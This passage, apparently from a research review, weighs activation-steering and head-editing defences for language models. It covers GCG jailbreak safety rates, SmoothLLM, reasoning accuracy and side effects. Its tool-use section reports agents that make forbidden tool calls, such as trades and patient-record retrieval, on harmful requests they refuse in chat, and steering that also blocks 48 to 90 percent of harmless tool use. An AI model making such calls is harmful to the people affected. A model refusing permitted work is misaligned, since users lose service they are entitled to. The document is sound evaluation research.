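Results also vary for reasons other than the random seed. Unedited Llama-3-8B has GCG safety rates of 72, 75, 77, 81 and 84 percent in different tests in the same paper. Edited Mistral scored 87 percent in the main comparison but averaged 95.0 percent in the repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The team says seed noise can explain small discrepancies, but this gap is 13 times the standard deviation, so something else must have differed, perhaps the attack prompts.

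Comparisons are therefore most reliable within a single test, and even there small differences mean little. On three models, the edit averaged 98 percent against the GCG attack, compared with 97 percent for SmoothLLM, a defence that runs the model on several randomly altered copies of each prompt. The two are effectively tied on safety, but SmoothLLM needs several times as much computation.

### Reasoning, code and long conversations

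Most of the capability tests in these studies are short. Neither Chu and colleagues nor Obidov and colleagues tested long reasoning, programming, tool use or long conversations.

A long answer gives small errors more chances to matter, because the model builds on what it has already written. Suppose an edit adds a probability $\varepsilon$ of a fatal slip at each token. An answer of $n$ tokens then avoids such a slip with probability

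$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

If the probability of an error at each token, $\varepsilon$, is 0.0005, a 10-token answer is error-free 99.5 percent of the time, but a 2,000-token solution is error-free only 37 percent of the time. This overstates the effect because models can notice and correct some mistakes, but the effect would hardly show on an exam that needs only one letter per answer.

AttentionSwitch should be less affected by this because it is inactive while the model generates its answer. But in a long conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the next prompt, and the method would presumably scale heads when the model processes them too.

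The evidence from harder tests is mixed. Head Competition Steering hurt Qwen2.5-7B's instruction following much more than its MMLU score, but the head edits that Cai and colleagues used to improve mathematical reasoning did little damage. On 280 competition-style problems, accuracy went from 81.4 to 83.2 percent in Qwen3-8B, from 48.6 to 47.5 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 50.4 to 50.7 in Gemma-2-9B. The same method also had almost no effect on the simple instructions, so it may have done little harm only because its effects were weak in general.

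Stronger steering did hurt long reasoning in the same benchmark. Three whole-layer methods meant to shorten Llama's reasoning shortened it by 19 to 23 percent but cut accuracy from 50.6 percent to between 30.6 and 33.8 percent. Asking the model to be brief shortened its reasoning by 30 percent and lowered accuracy only to 47.2 percent.

The benchmark's multi-turn tool tasks were too hard to reveal much. The unedited models succeeded on 8.3, 3.0 and 0.5 percent of them, and head edits changed each figure by less than half a percentage point. Gemma's improvement in deciding whether to use a tool mostly disappeared when the next step also had to succeed, as the success rate for both steps rose only from 20.5 to 21.3 percent.

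Steering can also change answers in ways that an exam doesn't score. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered whole layers in three models and rated the answers on 67 behaviours, using prompts that included coding and borderline-harmful requests. Although they kept the steering too weak to make the text break down, steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. The most common pattern was a shift between detailed and terse answers. Steering the detection of harmful intent had fewer side effects, changing nine other behaviours in Gemma-3-4B. The ratings measure behaviour, so they don't show whether the code still worked.

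The most worrying results on refusal come from models that can use tools. Gupta and colleagues gave models tools for jobs such as placing trades and retrieving patient records, then checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions. With tools available, a model made an unsafe call for between 10 and 52 percent of the harmful requests it refused in plain chat.

Steering along the refusal direction reduced unsafe calls mainly by making the models use tools less. In Qwen3-14B, the strongest setting that still produced coherent text cut unsafe calls from 54 to 24 percent of harmful requests, but it also cut tool use on harmless requests from 66 to 48 percent. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, removing nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87 to 90 percent of harmless ones. A weaker setting in Mistral cut unsafe calls from 27 to 17 percent without reducing harmless tool use. But wherever a steered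 model still called tools on more than a tenth of harmful requests, over half of those calls were unsafe.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) also finds that steering refusals in text affects tool use very unevenly. Depending on the model, it lowered harmful tool calls by as much as 71.4 points or raised them by as much as 11.9. Both studies steered along a general refusal direction instead of editing selected heads, so head edits may behave differently. Testing this would require counting the edited model's harmful tool calls, because a safety rate based on written answers doesn't include them.
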